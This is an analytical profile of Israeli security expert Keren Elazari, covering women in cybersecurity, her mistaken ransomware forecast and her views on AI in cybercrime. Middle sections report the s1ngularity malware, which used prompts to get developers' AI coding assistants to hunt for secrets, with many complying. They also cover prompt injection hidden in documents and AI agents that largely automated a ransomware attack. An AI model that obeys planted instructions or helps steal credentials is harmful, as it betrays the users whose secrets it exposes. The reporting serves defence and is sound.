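Elazari told NoCamels that few women were visible in the field because they weren't connected to one another, and because many avoided conferences where they were uncomfortable or had to prove themselves five or ten times over. She said that people perhaps half her age had asked her at a recent conference whether she had a computer science degree, and that she had answered yes, from 20 years ago. Neither of her degrees is in that subject, so she may have been joking or thinking of individual courses. She was complaining that she still had to answer the question after more than 25 years in the field.

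Her remedy is role models and contacts, which Leading Cyber Ladies offers. Israel's National Cyber Directorate did something similar for International Women's Day in 2022, sending out a list of female experts who could speak in public. Both measures mainly help women who already work in security, though they might attract others. Elazari said the number of women was rising, but there are no figures on how many entered the profession because of her network.

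### *Women in Tech*

Elazari also contributed to *Women in Tech*, a career guide by the American security specialist Tarah Wheeler for women who work in technology or want to. Sasquatch Books published it in 2016. The book combines advice with personal stories from seven contributors. The other six are Angie Chang, Katie Cunningham, Miah Johnson, Kristin Toth Smith, Kamilah Taylor and the game developer Brianna Wu.

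On her website, Keren Elazari describes the book as collaborative and her part in it as "her story and experience", but she doesn't say what she wrote. Library records list the book under her name, which can give the impression that she wrote it. Her website also quotes Forbes recommending the guide to "the aspiring or experienced female tech professional".

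## What has she said about cyber threats and AI?

In a 2017 interview with New America, Elazari said security work was about "safeguarding our way of life", and gave manipulated elections and attacks on hospitals as examples of threats. She said most people misunderstand this and think the work is about protecting secrets such as passwords. She worried less about who could read the data from a pacemaker than about whether the device was safe from attack.

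She dated the era of cyber warfare from the 2010 discovery of Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges for enriching uranium. In her view, it showed that 15,000 lines of code could change history by preventing the development of nuclear weapons. The damage to the centrifuges supports her point about physical safety, but she overstated its effect, because Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium.

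Elazari has held this view ever since. In 2019 she told MIT Technology Review that the industry had begun to talk about "cybersecurity" instead of "information security" because people now trust their lives to connected cars, aircraft and medical equipment. One of her current talks, advertised by the lecture agency Premium Speakers, describes phones, hospitals and water systems as the front line of digital warfare. Safety still depends partly on protecting secrets, since a stolen password is one of the most common ways into a hospital's network.

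The first threat she named in 2017 was the concentration of power in a few technology companies and cloud providers. She feared the world would split between American and Chinese suppliers, with little choice in between, and hoped European and Middle Eastern companies would soften the split. She saw this as a civic problem as well as a security one. The same worry now applies to AI. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* compared the hacking ability of freely downloadable models with that of models from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

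### A wrong forecast about ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can charge for unlocking them. In August 2019 Elazari told MIT Technology Review that it had been "super trendy" in 2017 and 2018 but was "no longer that profitable", because more organisations were restoring their files from backups instead of paying. She said criminals had found a much more lucrative approach in cryptojacking, which means secretly using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

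Mining earns new coins from a currency's network by running long calculations. A cryptojacker keeps the coins while the victim pays for the computing. Elazari said the usual targets were badly configured cloud servers, which are powerful and whose owners might notice nothing until they got a bill for tens of thousands of dollars. She said home computers were mostly too weak to bother with, except gamers' machines.

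Her forecast was wrong. In *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Technology of Tomorrow*, a 2024 talk for the data-storage company Nasuni, she called ransomware "perhaps the most successful form of cybercrime on the planet" without mentioning that she had expected the opposite five years earlier. She said victims had paid more than $1 billion in 2023, a figure that comes from tracing cryptocurrency payments and leaves out the cost of repairs.

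Backups failed to end ransomware because criminals began copying files before encrypting them and threatening to publish the copies, a tactic the industry calls double extortion. A backup can restore the files but can't keep them private. Elazari had told New America in 2017 that as far as secrets were concerned, the horses had already left the barn, but companies were soon paying millions to keep their secrets from being published.

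In 2022 she told Silicon Republic that double extortion was one of two "incredible innovations" in the ransomware business. The other was ransomware-as-a-service, which she explained in the Nasuni talk with the example of LockBit, then the most successful gang. LockBit's developers wrote the malware and recruited affiliates, who broke into companies and gave the developers about 20% of each ransom. The ransom note included a job advertisement for insiders willing to sell access to their employers. LockBit demanded $70 million from the chipmaker TSMC.

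BlackCat, another gang, encrypted about a hundred of the main servers at MGM, a casino company, after an English-speaking accomplice talked a help desk into giving him access. The hackers said the call took ten minutes. In early 2024 BlackCat apparently received almost $22 million after attacking an American healthcare company, then disappeared. Some researchers think it kept its affiliates' share of the money.

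These sums help explain why cryptojacking didn't take over. A cryptojacker can earn only what the stolen computing time is worth, but a ransom depends on what the victim stands to lose. Elazari's broader point in 2019, that criminals keep inventing new business models, has held up much better than her forecast.

### From an arms race to WormGPT

In the 2019 interview, Elazari also said the world might be in an arms race over AI for attack and defence, and that the real contest was to recruit the people who could build it. She thought the United States was ahead, though she didn't compare it with any other country, and that it would have to keep investing in talent to stay there. Talent still matters for building the best models, but criminals can misuse a model that somebody else has built.

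By March 2024 she was studying how they did so. In The CyberWire's *Keren Elazari on the Hacker Mindset* (2024), she was most worried about trust, because billions of people were due to vote that year and could no longer be sure that a video or phone call was real. Automated calls had already played fake audio to voters in New Hampshire. She said the flaws in deepfakes mattered little because they were already fooling people, and she was more concerned that so few organisations used tools to detect them. According to Brady (2024), in *The Future of Cybersecurity*, a webinar that September for the compliance company Drata included the case of a finance worker in Hong Kong who joined a video call in which his chief financial officer and several colleagues were all fake.

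In the Nasuni talk, Elazari described the three usual ways ransomware gets in: phishing emails, stolen passwords and flaws in network equipment. She said AI had sped up all three. It could write a phishing email in fluent English, translate it and produce a hundred variations. But she was sceptical about WormGPT, a model advertised to criminals for a subscription fee. She said it wasn't clear that WormGPT could write malware at all, and that it might be a way for criminals to scam less technical criminals.

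She was less careful with numbers, saying in the same talk that attackers could now work "a hundred times faster". Brady's recap puts AI-assisted phishing at ten times faster. Neither source explains how its figure was measured.

Elazari still expected AI to help defenders a good deal. She told The CyberWire that an analyst might soon type a question, such as whether a newly published flaw affected the company, and have a language model query all the company's security tools for the answer. That would let employers hire people with less experience. She described herself as more optimistic about AI than most people.

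### Malware that asked AI assistants for help

Her current talk descriptions are gloomier. According to Premium Speakers, AI has made attacks quick, cheap and "available to almost anyone", and companies can't solve the problem by buying more automated tools. One talk is about attackers who exploit what people trust, including AI coding assistants, which write and run code for programmers. According to the description, malware "tried to recruit developers' own AI assistants" to steal secrets, and thousands of credentials leaked.

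The details match an August 2025 incident known as s1ngularity, though it doesn't name the malware. Attackers stole a digital key that let them publish new versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. For about four hours, developers who installed Nx could get a malicious version that searched their computers for sensitive data and uploaded it to public pages, according to the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, gives the time as just over five hours.

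The malware also used written prompts to ask AI assistants it found on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. Some refused but many complied, according to *s1ngularity*, by the blogger kfchou. Kurmi calls it the first documented case of malware using AI tools in this way. This helped the attackers because the assistants were already installed and victims were used to letting them read files.

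BeyondMachines reports that researchers at the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 working access tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub and about 20,000 leaked files. "Thousands of leaked credentials" is therefore plausible if it includes expired ones. But the talk description overstates the AI assistants' role, because the malware also searched for files itself and would probably have found many of the secrets without the assistants.

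Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) suggests that this kind of attack is spreading. AI models can't always distinguish data from instructions, so an attacker can hide commands in a document or web page that an AI assistant will read. Check Point's detections of longer malicious texts of this kind rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. The company sells protection against such attacks, but its warning is consistent with what happened at Nx.

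### "We log in"

Elazari gave her fullest recent account of AI in mid-2026, in *Hackers Don't Break In. They Log In*, an Illumio podcast interview. She said AI was giving attackers a growing advantage over defenders. She compared it to a time machine that lets attackers do in hours or days what used to take them weeks or months. She said defenders should get the same benefit but so far hadn't.

Part of her explanation is that a model looking for flaws can test whether an attack works, which gives it a clear signal to learn from. Training a model to write good repairs is harder. A repair has to fix the flaw without breaking anything else, and somebody then has to install it on many systems that all differ slightly.

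She nevertheless called the talk about AI finding new flaws "a major distraction". When a company hires her to test its defences by breaking in, she starts by looking for an employee's password or getting into the building with a smile and a wave. She doesn't start by writing a new attack, because that wastes time and money and is easy to detect. She tries to exploit a flaw in a public system only after about three easy methods have failed.

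Elazari cited Verizon's annual report on data breaches to show that criminals do the same. But Illumio's *The New ABCs of Cybersecurity*, an article about the interview, notes that software flaws have now overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in. Stolen credentials still play some part in 39% of breaches. Her slogan is therefore out of date for the first step of an attack, and it is harder to call AI's ability to find flaws a distraction. But this doesn't show that AI caused the change. Attackers also have plenty of old flaws to use. Elazari says organisations have fixed fewer than 30% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws.

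She recommends three basics: identity (replacing passwords with stronger ways to log in), visibility (knowing which systems you have) and containment (dividing a network so that an intruder can't move around it). All three are sensible, but Illumio, which hosted the interview, sells containment software.

Her example of poor visibility was OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people rushed to install on their own computers in early 2026. By default it accepted connections only from the same machine, but some users changed the setting without understanding it and opened the agent to the internet. Elazari ran a scan a couple of weeks before the interview and found thousands of installations still exposed.

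### Is AI helping attackers more than defenders?

The evidence that AI has made crime easier is strong. In July 2026, Axios reported that one hacker had used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack called JadePuffer, from writing the attack code to negotiating with the victim. When part of the code failed, the AI rewrote it in 31 seconds. In another case, a lone hacker needed 72 hours for an attack that would normally take weeks. Check Point reports that a developer used AI to produce VoidLink, an 88,000-line attack system, in less than a week.

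Elazari told Illumio that JadePuffer hadn't surprised her, because ransomware gangs invest heavily in new tools, in some cases 30% of their proceeds. She thought people would still have to choose the targets, collect the money and launder it. JadePuffer partly contradicts her, since the AI did the negotiating, but it handled the money badly. One analyst told Axios that the AI might have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom. The AI also failed to encrypt the files in a way that would let the victim recover them, so the victim had no reason to pay.

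"Available to almost anyone" is therefore an exaggeration for complete attacks, though a researcher at Sysdig, the company that discovered JadePuffer, thought someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. The phrase is closer to the truth for phishing and fraud. Check Point found criminals selling phishing kits with a built-in language model, as well as AI voice agents that trick people into reading out their login codes.

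Researchers at Google-owned Wiz disagree with Elazari about whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI. In Calcalist's *Wiz’s AI hacker hunter*, Gal Nagli, who earned more than $1 million from bug bounties before joining the company, said that defenders now had a built-in advantage because they already know what their company has exposed and can give that information to an AI, while an attacker has to work it out first. Nagli's team runs an AI agent that attacks about 200 customers' systems every week and finds thousands of critical flaws. His colleague Raaz Herzberg said that AI could also repair flaws automatically and at enormous scale.

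Elazari told Illumio almost the reverse, that attackers often know a company's network better than the company does. She described managers who believe their security tools cover everything, while an employee will admit over coffee that the tools miss a whole system run by another department. Both claims can be right, because a company may have the information somewhere without its security team having it. Wiz's customers connect all their cloud systems to one platform and pay for constant testing, whereas Elazari was talking about organisations that haven't finished introducing a second login step besides the password. AI probably favours defenders as well organised as Wiz's customers, but most aren't, so her view describes 2026 better.

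Constantin (2026) pointed out in *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down* that the same technology serves both attackers and defenders. In the preceding week, AI had found some security holes to fix and broken in through others.

At Wiz, AI already does much of a friendly hacker's work. Nagli told Calcalist that he used to wake up hoping he had found a flaw overnight. Now the AI agent reports that it has broken into an organisation and lists the secrets it found. Like an outside attacker, it starts without inside information, and it changes its approach based on the servers' responses. Herzberg said exceptionally talented researchers used to spend days or weeks on such a search. But Nagli added that AI sometimes makes things up, so the work still needs people with deep expertise.

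This is what Elazari wants friendly hackers to do: find a weakness and report it before criminals can use it. Cutting a search from weeks to a night is also hard to dismiss as a distraction. But somebody still has to repair what the agent finds, which she describes as the slow part. Nagli, who taught himself security while in the army, also said that a flood of reports invented by AI was making things harder for independent bug hunters. He expected the best of them to adapt or join companies like Wiz.

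### People in control

Elazari recommends training people to deal with these threats. She told Illumio that companies with large AI budgets should also send their staff to hacker conferences for five days a year, where they can watch others attack AI systems. She is wary of using one AI model to check another, a problem she called "turtles all the way down", because at some point somebody has to establish what is true.

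She told The Jerusalem Post (2026) in February that she was a "techno-optimist" and "not scared of AI". But she said that if people let AI build all their technology, "we're going to lose agency" and even the ability to understand it. She wants schools to teach children to think like hackers and to work with AI instead of leaving everything to it.

That is the closest she is known to have come to discussing loss of control of AI. She was talking about people who stop learning how their technology works, which could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. Researchers who worry about loss of control usually mean systems that act against their developers' intentions and that people can't stop. Elazari has taken no known public position on that risk or on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.
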